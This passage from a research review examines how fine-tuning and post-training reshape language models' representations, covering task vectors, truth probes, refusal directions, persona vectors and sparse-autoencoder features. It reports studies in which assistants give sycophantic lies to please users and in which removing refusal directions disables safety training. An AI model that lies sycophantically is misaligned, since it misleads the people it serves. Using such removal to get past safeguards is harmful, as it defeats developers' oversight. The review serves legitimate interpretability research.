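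The linear approximation did have less interference, since it kept a larger share of its own single-task accuracy. It was also better at negation, which means subtracting a task's vector to lower accuracy on that task. In the smaller model, negation lowered accuracy to 14.8 percent with the linear approximation and 24.0 percent with the real network, with about the same loss of ImageNet accuracy. Curvature seems to help a model learn each task while making the tasks harder to combine.

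Fine-tuning the linear approximation directly mostly avoided this trade-off in CLIP, though such a model takes two or three times as long to run. It worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning in an image classifier pre-trained on a fixed set of labels instead of text, where the merged model's accuracy was 41.8 percent rather than 54.9 percent.

The strongest evidence that linearity isn't sufficient for combining skills comes from networks with random starting weights. After ordinary training, the smaller network averaged 48.5 percent accuracy on the separate tasks, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network. The linear approximation averaged 27.8 percent on the separate tasks and 3.8 percent after the vectors were added. Curvature can't have caused that drop, because a linear approximation has none. The updates must have interfered by changing the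 outputs for one another's inputs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that weight disentanglement arises during pre-training. They also found that, in pre-trained CLIP, the parts of the neural tangent kernel used to learn a satellite-image task were much stronger on satellite images than on pictures of cars. This separation was much weaker in a randomly initialised network. Both results fit the idea that pre-training separates inputs so that learning about one kind doesn't change how the model handles the others. However, the random networks had learned their tasks poorly, so a fairer comparison would train them until they did about as well as the pre-trained ones.

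### How the relationship between tasks matters

Li and colleagues, who ran the coloured-digit experiment, proved conditions under which adding and negating task vectors works in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In their setting, some tokens in an input point to one label, others point to the opposite label, and the majority determines the correct label. The proof doesn't assume that the network stays close to linear, so it covers a case that the first-order account leaves out.

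They add the first task's vector at full strength and the second with coefficient $\lambda$. Let $c$ measure how closely the two tasks' patterns agree, with zero for unrelated tasks and a positive value for aligned ones. For unrelated and aligned tasks, the merged model learns both if

$$\lambda \ge 1 - c + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. Unrelated tasks need a coefficient a little above 1. Aligned tasks need less, because the first vector already does part of the second task's work. The experiment with coloured digits agrees, since the best coefficient was 1.4 for unrelated tasks and 0.2 for aligned ones.

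For unrelated tasks, negation succeeds with any coefficient of zero or below. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a coefficient of zero means never adding the second task. For contradictory tasks, the coefficient must lie within a range that depends on how strongly the tasks conflict.

Li and colleagues also proved that a combination of task vectors can handle a new task, provided that at least one of the original tasks is related to it. In a test with coloured digits, the new task resembled the first original task and conflicted with the second. Combining the two task vectors with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6, respectively, gave 91.7 percent accuracy on the new task. The two separate models scored 88.1 and 45.1 percent, and a model trained directly on the new task scored 92.2 percent.

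A failed merge of contradictory tasks is therefore not evidence that either model has lost the pattern they share. But the theory is about a one-layer model, which has no middle layers, so it can't show what happens to the middle layers of a large model.

### From weights to hidden states

Disentanglement is a property of outputs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked for a similar regularity in hidden states. They took two models, A and B, that started from the same pre-trained weights and learned different tasks. If $h_\ell(\theta)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, cross-task linearity means that

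$$h_\ell\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)\approx\alpha\,h_\ell(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)\,h_\ell(\theta_B)$$

for every layer and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, averaging the two models' weights gives roughly the same hidden states as running both models and averaging the results.

For the function $w_1w_2$, the weights (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2) both give 1.20, while their average, (1.1, 1.1), gives 1.21. The weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 3, but their average, (2, 2), gives 4.

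Zhou and colleagues compared the merged model's hidden state with the average of model A's and model B's hidden states in two ways. They first measured the cosine between the merged and average states. Two nearly identical models would pass this test automatically, so they compared the result with the cosine between A's and B's hidden states. They then compared lengths by projecting the merged state onto the average state and dividing the projection's length by the average state's length, which should give 1 if the two states match.

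The main experiments used small image networks. One learned handwritten digits and then rotated versions of them, and another learned five classes of images and then other groups of five. In both, the cosines and length ratios were close to 1, although models A and B clearly differed. Zhou and colleagues used T5 only in the part of the study on model merging, which used existing fine-tuned models, and left a thorough study of large language models to future work.

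The cosine test is not very strict, because both hidden states inherit much from the base model, which pushes their cosine towards 1. In the small example, 1.21 and 1.20 differ by under 1 percent of the total but by about 5 percent of the change from the starting value of 1. Subtracting the base model's hidden state first would show more clearly whether the changes add. Small errors in hidden states can also change a model's answers, so cross-task linearity can hold approximately even though CLIP's linear approximation has poor accuracy.

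### Adding and subtracting in hidden states

Cross-task linearity turns operations on weights into operations on hidden states. Adding $\lambda(\tau_A+\tau_B)$ to the base model puts it halfway between two models, one with $2\lambda\tau_A$ added and one with $2\lambda\tau_B$ added. Its hidden states should therefore be roughly the average of theirs. The base model is likewise halfway between the models with $+\lambda\tau$ and $-\lambda\tau$, which gives

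$$h_\ell(\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\tau)\approx h_\ell(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\big[h_\ell(\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\tau)-h_\ell(\theta_{\text{pre}})\big]$$

Subtracting a task vector should reverse the change that adding it makes to the hidden states. Zhou and colleagues found that both relations held approximately at $\lambda = 0.4$.

They then tested whether the base model could use the averaged hidden states. They took two fine-tuned CLIP models, averaged their hidden states at the ninth block of layers, and passed the result through the base model's remaining blocks. The combined network did well on both tasks. With hidden states from only one of the fine-tuned models, it did well only on that model's task.

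This is the study's most direct evidence about representations. The base model's later layers could use the fine-tuned models' hidden states without a trained layer in between, and a large rotation of those states would probably have prevented this. At least in these image models, fine-tuning kept the coordinates compatible with the base model's through most of the network. The test covers only information needed for the two tasks.

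### What shared pre-training contributes

Zhou and colleagues varied how long an image network trained before fine-tuning, from 0 to 20 passes through the data. Longer pre-training brought the fine-tuned models closer to cross-task linearity. So did replacing some of the fine-tuning examples with examples from pre-training. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks mattered less.

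They also proved a bound on the error. For a single output, with $\kappa$ as the maximum curvature,

$$\text{error}\le\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\kappa\,\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2+\text{higher-order terms}$$

For $w_1w_2$, the curvature is 1. The squared distance between (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2) is 0.08, so the bound at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.01. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), the squared distance is 8 and the bound is 1. Both bounds equal the errors found above. Zhou and colleagues report that in real networks, the error correlates strongly with this combination of curvature and distance.

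The bound does not involve meaning. Longer pre-training and more familiar data might promote cross-task linearity only because they let fine-tuning succeed with smaller changes to the weights. The weak effect of longer fine-tuning counts somewhat against this explanation, but the weights may have changed little after the first few passes over the data. Separating the explanations would require varying the amount of pre-training while keeping the distance between the fine-tuned models fixed.

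Cross-task linearity is also weaker than weight disentanglement. Zhou and colleagues prove that if it carries over from one pair of models to the next, a merged model's output is a sum of parts, one for each task vector. However, those parts can be nonzero on other tasks' inputs, so cross-task linearity explains why the effects of task vectors add but not why they stay separate.

### The same task in different models

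Weights from unrelated models can't be compared directly, so ordinary task arithmetic can't show whether two such models learn a task in the same way. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) instead compares how fine-tuning changes the models' similarity scores. It uses vision-language models, which represent each image and each text prompt as a vector and match them by cosine similarity. Its "descriptor" of a task is a table with one row per image and one column per prompt. Each entry is the similarity after fine-tuning minus the similarity before. If fine-tuning raises the similarity between a forest photograph and the word "forest" from 0.20 to 0.35, that entry is 0.15.

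Across six model families and eight tasks, descriptors of the same task in different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for descriptors of different tasks within one model. The separation didn't hold for every pair. Two satellite-image tasks reached 0.57 within a model, above the same-task average, whereas car recognition and scene recognition had a similarity of −0.15.

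A cosine of 0.47 leaves a lot of disagreement. Suppose each descriptor is a shared part plus an unrelated residual that is $r$ times as long. The cosine between two descriptors would then be

$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}=0.47,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx 1.06$$

The part specific to each model is therefore about as large as the part they share, as Park and Cho acknowledge.

Even so, descriptors transferred well between models. Park and Cho edited the last layer of one model to reproduce the descriptors of two tasks learned by two other models. Accuracy rose by 18.1 points on one task and 11.6 on the other, which was 80 and 74 percent of the gain from using the model's own descriptors. A random table of the same size sharply reduced accuracy, so the gain depended on the pattern in the descriptor. Addition and negation also worked in audio-text models, but analogies did not.

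Some of the agreement follows from the training objective. Any model that learns to label satellite images must make each image more similar to its correct label, and the descriptor measures that kind of change. A test on data not used in the fit is more informative. Combining the descriptors of two aerial-image datasets raised average accuracy on a third from 70.4 to 76.1 percent, even though the edit used none of the third dataset's images or class names. So the change extends beyond the labels used, at least to closely related ones.

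The method compares text prompts with images or sounds, so it can't be applied to text-only models without changes. Its results suggest that different models adapt to a task in partly similar ways, but it measures what fine-tuning changes, not which of the base model's other distinctions remain.

### Does task arithmetic show that semantic structure survives?

We can infer from the success of task arithmetic that fine-tuning must preserve the base model's semantic structure only if we accept three premises: that adding task vectors combines skills, that it can do so only if the changes interfere little, and that they interfere little only if the base model's structure survives.

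Skills combine, although merged models lose more performance as the number of tasks grows. The claim about interference is close to true by definition if it covers only the tasks being merged. Full weight disentanglement also requires the outputs on every other input to stay the same. Fine-tuned language models don't meet that requirement. For example, Llama-3.2-1B almost entirely stopped translating correctly after it learned to classify film reviews.

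Low interference between task vectors is weak evidence that the model's semantic structure has survived. Suppose the gap between animals and vehicles on the toy sheet equals four times a weight that starts at 1, and a task vector lowers that weight to 0. The gap disappears, even though its size is a linear function of the weight. A second task vector that widens the gap between large and small things would still combine perfectly with the first, provided that neither task requires telling animals from vehicles. Adding task vectors can therefore succeed even when a distinction that nobody tested has been completely erased.

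Successful merging is evidence against some kinds of reorganisation. If words are pictured as points on a sheet, one fine-tuned model might turn the sheet a quarter turn clockwise and another a quarter turn anticlockwise. Averaging their hidden states would then put every word at the same point. Under cross-task linearity, the model with averaged weights would have roughly these averaged hidden states, so it would be useless. Models that merge well have probably not moved their representations in incompatible ways, though they could both have moved them in the same way.

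The main rival explanation is that task vectors are small and nearly perpendicular, so adding one rarely disturbs what another does. Fine-tuning often changes individual weights very little, high learning rates make merging worse, and the bound on cross-task linearity depends on distance. In GPT-2, a random vector as large as the toxicity vector had no measurable effect. If one task's vector is as irrelevant to a second task as a random vector, adding it should do the second task little harm, whatever fine-tuning has done to the model's semantic organisation.

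Small updates whose effects add together probably explain much of the success of task arithmetic, but they can't explain all of it. The linear approximation of CLIP lost about half or more of the benefit of merging, so the updates were too large for the first-order account to suffice. Networks with random starting weights failed even when effects added exactly, so pre-training must supply something besides small updates. The most likely candidate is a base model that already represents different kinds of input differently. Task arithmetic is therefore reasonable evidence, mostly from image models, that fine-tuning relies on structure from pre-training. It is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model keeps the rest of that structure. Probing for distinctions unrelated to the tasks tests this more directly.

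## What does post-training do to knowledge, truthfulness and refusal?

Post-training seems to largely preserve how a base model handles simple facts and distinguishes true statements from false ones. It changes refusal more. A direction that makes a base model refuse requests often has little effect on the assistant built from it, although directions taken from assistants do work in base models.

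Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the finished assistants, called instruct models, and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. The supervised version of Llama was trained separately from the same base on Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, so it is not an intermediate stage of the official assistant.

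### Where facts pass through the network

Du and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching within one model, to find out which hidden states carry a fact. They paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The model had to label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE".

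The method runs the model three times. The first two runs record the hidden states for the true and the false statement. The third processes the false statement again, but with one hidden state replaced by the state from the same token and layer of the true run. The researchers then compute

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If a patch raises the probability of "TRUE" from 0.1 to 0.8, and "FALSE" has the remaining probability in both cases, $M$ rises from −2.2 to 1.4, so the patched hidden state carries information the model uses for its answer. Repeating this for every token and layer and averaging over many pairs gives a map of where this information passes.

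The maps covered statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, along with negated versions of these statements. In the Llama family, the base model's map had a correlation of about 0.98 or higher with each post-trained model's map on every dataset. On facts taken from the Tulu fine-tuning data, the correlation was above 0.99. Mistral's results were similar except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation for the supervised model was −0.08. That model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78 percent on false statements, so patching could reveal little.

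The Tulu facts rule out the objection that post-training never included the facts being tested. But they include the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris, which the base model had almost certainly learned already. The experiment therefore can't show where a model stores a fact it first encounters during fine-tuning.

The correlations also lack a baseline, which makes 0.98 hard to interpret. Du and colleagues sorted the scores into 20 bins and set the lower ten to zero, which removes much of the variation among unimportant positions. The remaining scores were mostly at the subject, the object and the last token, which any competent model has to use to judge the statement. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and split the city sentences into the same pattern of tokens, so correlating their maps would have shown how closely two unrelated models agree. The maps also locate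 the hidden states that carry a fact, which are not necessarily next to the weights that store it.

### Old states in new models, and new states in old ones

Two models could store facts in the same locations but encode them differently, so Du and colleagues tested this by patching hidden states between models. They recorded the base model's hidden states on a true statement and inserted them into a post-trained model that was processing the corresponding false one. This almost always moved the answer towards "TRUE". Patching from the post-trained model into the base model often failed. They report these results as heat maps without a summary number, so the failure rate is unclear.

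They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of knowledge and develops new ones. For example, the base model might encode a fact along direction $a$, which its later layers respond to. The post-trained model might encode the same fact partly along a new direction $b$, and its later layers would respond to both. States from the base model would then still work in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model would work less well in the base model, because its later layers don't respond to $b$.

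The forward result is the better-supported half of this conclusion, because the patches would have been very unlikely to work if the later layers had stopped responding to the old coordinates.

The backward failures could also occur without any new structure, if post-training halved the strength of the signal along $a$ and doubled the later layers' response to it. The base model's states would then still work in the new model, with twice their usual effect, while the new model's states would have only half their usual effect in the base model. Rescaling the states before patching them would help to distinguish re-weighting from new structure.

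### The truthfulness direction

Du and colleagues next estimated a truthfulness direction for each model from its average hidden states for true and false statements. The directions from the base, supervised and instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarities. To test whether this similarity mattered in practice, they used the base model's direction to probe and steer the post-trained models. They estimated each direction from five kinds of statement and tested it on a sixth.

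For steering towards "TRUE", they measured the effect on false statements as

$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

where $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before the intervention, and $\tilde P$ is the same difference afterwards. A score of 1 means that the model became certain of the wrong label. A matching formula covers true statements. The table gives the results for the Llama instruct model.

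| Statements about | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
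| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base probe came within 4 points of the model's own probe on every dataset, and the steering effects differed by no more than 0.04. The differences were even smaller for the supervised Llama model. The largest probe gap for Mistral's instruct model was 4.7 points, but the base probe did better there, as it did in most of the larger gaps. Du and colleagues left the supervised Mistral model out of this test because it did no better than guessing.

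The old probes continued to work far better here than near the top of BERT after part-of-speech training. Layer depth probably explains part of the difference, since the Llama probes used layer 12 of 32, well below the layers that fine-tuning usually changes most.

Du and colleagues also looked for the reason assistants are often more confident in their answers than base models. They examined entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer and change how spread out the output probabilities are while barely affecting which token is most likely. Of the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model, eight to ten were the same before and after post-training. Their properties had also hardly changed, so the difference in confidence must have another cause.

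### Beyond simple true and false statements

The truth of a statement like "The otter is a mammal" does not depend on who is asking or what they want to hear. A model could keep its truthfulness direction for such statements and still change how it represents its own lies. Logically complex statements are a smaller concern, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes mostly worked on negated statements too, and did better in more capable models.

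Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a harder case, sycophantic lying. They asked a model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again, adding that the user was an expert who believed a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted it as a lie.

The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then tested them on these lies. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen lie (0.5 is guessing). In the 70-billion-weight Llama, the score fell from 0.74 for the base model to 0.62 for the assistant. In the 8-billion version, the assistant's score was 0.59. The score also fell from base model to assistant in the 3-billion Llama and in two Qwen models, though in Qwen it fell only when the researchers constrained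 the probes more tightly.

Post-training had not removed the distinction, since a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each in the 70-billion-parameter assistant. But it had changed how sycophantic lying related to other falsehoods, so a lie detector built on plain facts missed more of it. Du and colleagues could not have found this reorganisation with the statements they used. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether reversing it makes an assistant more honest.

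They also found that directions that detect truth well don't always work well for controlling it. In the 8-billion-parameter assistant, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth usually made the model slightly more likely to prefer correct answers to factual questions. Steering along the direction shared by all the kinds made it slightly less likely to do so. The large effects that Du and colleagues report are on how a model labels somebody else's statement, and may not carry over to what the model says itself.

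### Refusal

Earlier work found that one direction largely controls whether an assistant refuses a request. Du and colleagues estimated this direction for each model from its responses to harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained Llama models. Du and colleagues then tested whether each direction could make a model refuse 100 harmless requests, counting any answer that began with a phrase such as "I can't" as a refusal.

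| Model | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In the three finished assistants, the base model's direction did far worse than the assistant's own. Du and colleagues also tested whether the directions could affect refusals of harmful requests. The base direction made little difference in the Llama and Gemma assistants, but in Qwen it had nearly as much effect as the assistant's own direction. They count all three as poor transfer, but the Qwen result doesn't support that.

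The supervised Llama model is another exception, at 85 percent. Du and colleagues speculate that supervised fine-tuning makes a model easier to push into refusing, and that the instruct model's preference training then reduces this tendency. Since the instruct model wasn't trained from the supervised one, comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training.

The supervised model's refusal direction made the instruct model refuse 98 percent of harmless requests. The two models were post-trained separately, but their refusal directions were largely interchangeable, even though neither closely resembled the base model's. Either the shared base model makes some directions much easier to use for refusal than others, or the two sets of training data were similar enough to produce the same result.

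Refusal may not have moved as far as the low cosine suggests. Base Llama refused only 21 percent of the harmful requests, so the difference between its responses to harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects recognising harm. In the instruct model, which refused 98 percent, recognising harm and refusing nearly always occur together. The two directions may therefore describe different things. Du and colleagues also took the Llama directions from different tokens in differently formatted prompts. This can't fully explain the low cosine, because they used the same token position for both versions of Gemma and Qwen. Cosine similarity is itself a weak guide. In tests by Ying and colleagues, it explained 56 percent of the variation in how well truth probes transferred, compared with 98 percent for a version that gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary most.

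A single direction may not capture refusal in every model. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which studies why assistants that refuse in conversation sometimes comply when they can use tools, found that one direction governed refusal of text requests in some model families but not in others. In those other families, comparing a single direction from before post-training with one from after could miss much of what changed or stayed the same.

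### Refusal before post-training

Base models can also refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the assistants built from them. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of these requests and the assistants refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests.

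Kissane and colleagues and Du and colleagues both tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but drew nearly opposite conclusions. Kissane and colleagues found that the assistants' refusal directions worked in the base models, and concluded that post-training had reinforced an existing mechanism. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training had changed the direction, because the base models' directions worked poorly in the assistants. The results don't conflict, since one group transferred directions from assistant to base and the other from base to assistant.

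*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) measured how closely base models' hidden states aligned with the refusal directions of the corresponding assistants. The alignment was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, much as in the assistants. So base models already separate harmful from harmless requests along the direction that the assistants later use for refusing.

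That is compatible with a low cosine between the two models' own directions. Suppose the assistant's refusal direction is (4, 0), and in the base model harmful and harmless requests differ on average by (1, 3). The base model separates them by 1 along the assistant's direction, but the cosine between the two vectors is only

$$\frac{4}{4\times\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.32$$

Adding the base vector to the assistant gives it a quarter of the usual push towards refusal and a larger push in some other direction. Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so the weaker push towards refusal could explain the weak forward transfer. If so, post-training strengthened one part of what the base model already represented, and the assistant came to depend on that part.

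*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reconstructed the refusal direction of a Gemma assistant model from a dictionary of features learned on the base model. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original direction, and a dictionary adapted to chat data raised this to 0.98. Most of the refusal direction, but not all of it, can be expressed using features the base model already had.

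These base models may not have learned to refuse from ordinary text. Recent pre-training data may contain conversations with earlier assistants, and developers sometimes deliberately add synthetic text and instruction examples. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested Llama 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. The directions also transferred less well between it and the assistant fine-tuned from it. Pythia 12B, trained on an older public dataset, refused 13 percent of the requests. Post-training may therefore reinforce refusal in newer models partly because their pre-training data already contained assistant-like text.

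### Character traits

Developers also use post-training to give an assistant its character. Researchers study this with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as rudeness. They estimate each vector by having a model write with and without the trait.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They could extract working persona vectors after only 0.22 percent of pre-training. Vectors from the base model still steered the model after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

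Supervised fine-tuning reduced the vectors' effect only for impoliteness, which fits the polite tone of its example answers. Most of the reduction occurred during DPO, and reinforcement learning added little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates these directions and post-training only adjusts how strongly they act.

The earliest vectors steered the finished assistant even though their cosine with those from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3. That is a real resemblance, since unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But it also means that a vector can work while pointing mostly in a different direction from the later one. Successful steering therefore shows that the assistant still responds to some part of the old direction, but doesn't rule out considerable change in the rest. Likewise, the low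 cosine between refusal directions doesn't prove on its own that they have little in common.

A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results for most traits. For "evil", however, vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the assistant. Refusal also showed poor forward transfer, and safety training deliberately targets both behaviours. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that directions are most likely to stop working where post-training counteracts them most strongly.

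Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates an assistant's normal character from the other roles it can play. They compared hidden states for up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions of variation among the roles were nearly identical in the base and instruct models. Both models processed the same text, written by the instruct model, so the result shows that they represent the roles similarly when given the same text, but doesn't show whether the base model would play them the same way.

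Lu and colleagues then steered the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the assistant direction from the instruct versions. When asked to continue sentences such as "My job is to", the base models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often mentioned a spiritual purpose. The assistant's character thus seems to build on helpful human roles from pre-training, with associations such as being an AI added later. Transferring a direction from assistant to base also worked for refusal, but this doesn't show that a direction estimated in the base model would control the assistant.

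### Larger and reasoning-trained models

Du and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion weights, and used the largest only for refusal. The studies of sycophantic lying and the assistant direction included models with up to 70 billion weights, but neither repeated the patching experiments or the test of whether refusal transfers forward at that size. A larger model might have more room to add new representations without disturbing the old ones, or it might need fewer additions because pre-training has already supplied more, but these experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities.

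There is even less evidence about models trained to reason at length before answering. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared such models with matched instruct models and found changes in refusal, more toxic and stereotyped answers, and worse ethical judgement. The deterioration tended to be greater when a reasoning model's output probabilities had moved further from the instruct model's. These results measure behaviour, so they don't show why refusal changed. The refusal direction might have moved, the model might respond to it less, or a long chain of reasoning might override a refusal signal that is still intact. Transferring directions between a reasoning model and its matched instruct model, both ways and at several strengths, would help distinguish these explanations.

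## Does fine-tuning build new features or reuse old ones?

Fine-tuning mostly seems to reuse features the model already had, by making them active in new situations or changing how strongly they act. Assistants also seem to have a few features with no clear counterpart in their base models. The number researchers find depends heavily on the tool they use, because some tools can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of old features, and others wrongly classify shared features as new.

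Testing a single direction, such as the one for refusal, can't show whether fine-tuning builds new features or reuses old ones, because a new feature could lie along a direction that nobody tested. Researchers therefore start from a list of many thousands of features.

### Applying the base model's dictionary to an assistant

A sparse autoencoder learns such a list, called a dictionary, from a model's hidden states at one layer. It rebuilds each hidden state $h$ as

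$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. For any one token, all but a few of the $f_j$ are zero. This restriction encourages each feature to specialise, for example in text about Python programming.

Researchers can learn a dictionary of features from the base model and use it to rebuild the fine-tuned model's hidden states. On the toy sheet, a dictionary might have features pointing left, right, up and down, for "animal", "vehicle", "large" and "small". If fine-tuning lifted some points off the sheet, no combination of these features could reach them, and the error would reveal a new direction. Reconstruction can also be poor without a new direction, for example when the hidden states are much longer than those in the dictionary's training data.

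A good reconstruction is also ambiguous. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, dog moves from (−2, 1) to (−1, −2). The dictionary reconstructs the new point perfectly, but as "slightly animal" and "very small". In a real model, a large rotation would usually spoil the reconstruction because the dictionary can combine only a few features at a time, though a few old features might still approximate a new direction.

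In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate dictionaries on the middle layers of base models and of the chat models fine-tuned from them. They replaced the chat model's hidden states with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's dictionary did about as well as the chat model's own, although in Mistral it needed more active features per token.

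The base dictionaries failed on a few hidden states with extreme lengths, mostly at the start of the text or at line breaks. These made up less than 1 percent of tokens, but Kissane and colleagues excluded them because the errors spread to later tokens. For the first version of Gemma 2B, by contrast, the dictionary did not transfer, and the weights of the base and chat models were unusually different. Transfer may therefore depend on how far fine-tuning has moved the weights.

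Kissane and colleagues concede that one of their measures is too lenient. It compares the loss after the replacement with the loss after setting the hidden states to zero, which was 10.37 in Mistral's assistant, compared with 1.70 for the intact model. A dictionary that raised the loss to 2.20 would still score

$$\frac{10.37-2.20}{10.37-1.70}\approx 0.94$$

even though the model's predictions had become clearly worse. The closeness of the two dictionaries is more informative than a high score for either.

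In Gemma 2 2B, a base dictionary raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the assistant, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The small gap suggests that the dictionary transfers well, but it left out a lot of useful information in both models, which could include anything that fine-tuning added.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared a dictionary trained on the base version of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 with one trained on the assistant version. On conversations the assistant had written, the base dictionary harmed the assistant's predictions only slightly more than the assistant's own dictionary did. The gap was larger when they measured how much of the variation in the hidden states each dictionary captured. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning re-weights old features and also adds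 some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. Such features could still be important even if their average effect is small, since a feature that triggers refusal matters for only a few tokens in a few conversations.

### The same features on different inputs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the model and the text. They tested six pairs of base and assistant models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion weights. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text increased the base dictionary's unexplained variance by about 5 percent. Switching to the assistant added only another 2 to 3 percent. So most of the increase that might be attributed to fine-tuning came from giving the dictionary an unfamiliar kind of text.

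To check whether the base dictionary worked on the assistant only because the two models' hidden states were nearly the same, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens for which those states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. Even there, the base dictionary rebuilt the assistant's hidden state more accurately than simply substituting the base model's hidden state. But the features active in the two models differed a lot. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, that means about 18 to 67 were the same.

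Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. The evidence that it recombines existing concepts is stronger than the evidence that it learns no new ones. On these tokens, the reconstruction error was still 30 to 70 percent as large as the difference between the two models, which is large enough to include new features that the dictionary missed. Some of the drift may also be an artefact of the dictionary, which keeps only the 100 most active features, so a slight change in the hidden state can replace one feature with another. Measuring the overlap after small random changes to the hidden state would show how much drift to expect from this effect alone.

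Their refusal experiment is more direct. In Gemma 2 2B, they approximated the assistant's refusal direction by combining the 64 dictionary features that were most selective for harmful requests in the assistant. They did the same with the 64 most selective features in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
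|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Removing the combination of features chosen using the assistant disabled its safety training about as well as removing the true refusal direction. These features all came from the base model's dictionary, so the base model already had directions that could control refusal, but they were not the ones that responded most to harmful requests.

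Those 64 features still capture only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). The rest of the direction may not be new, since the earlier sparse-autoencoder study rebuilt most of a Gemma assistant's refusal direction from base-model features. The comparison between the two lists is also flawed, because Galichin and colleagues read the assistant's hidden state at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at an ordinary line break. Some features may therefore reflect the template rather than a change in how the model treats harmful requests.

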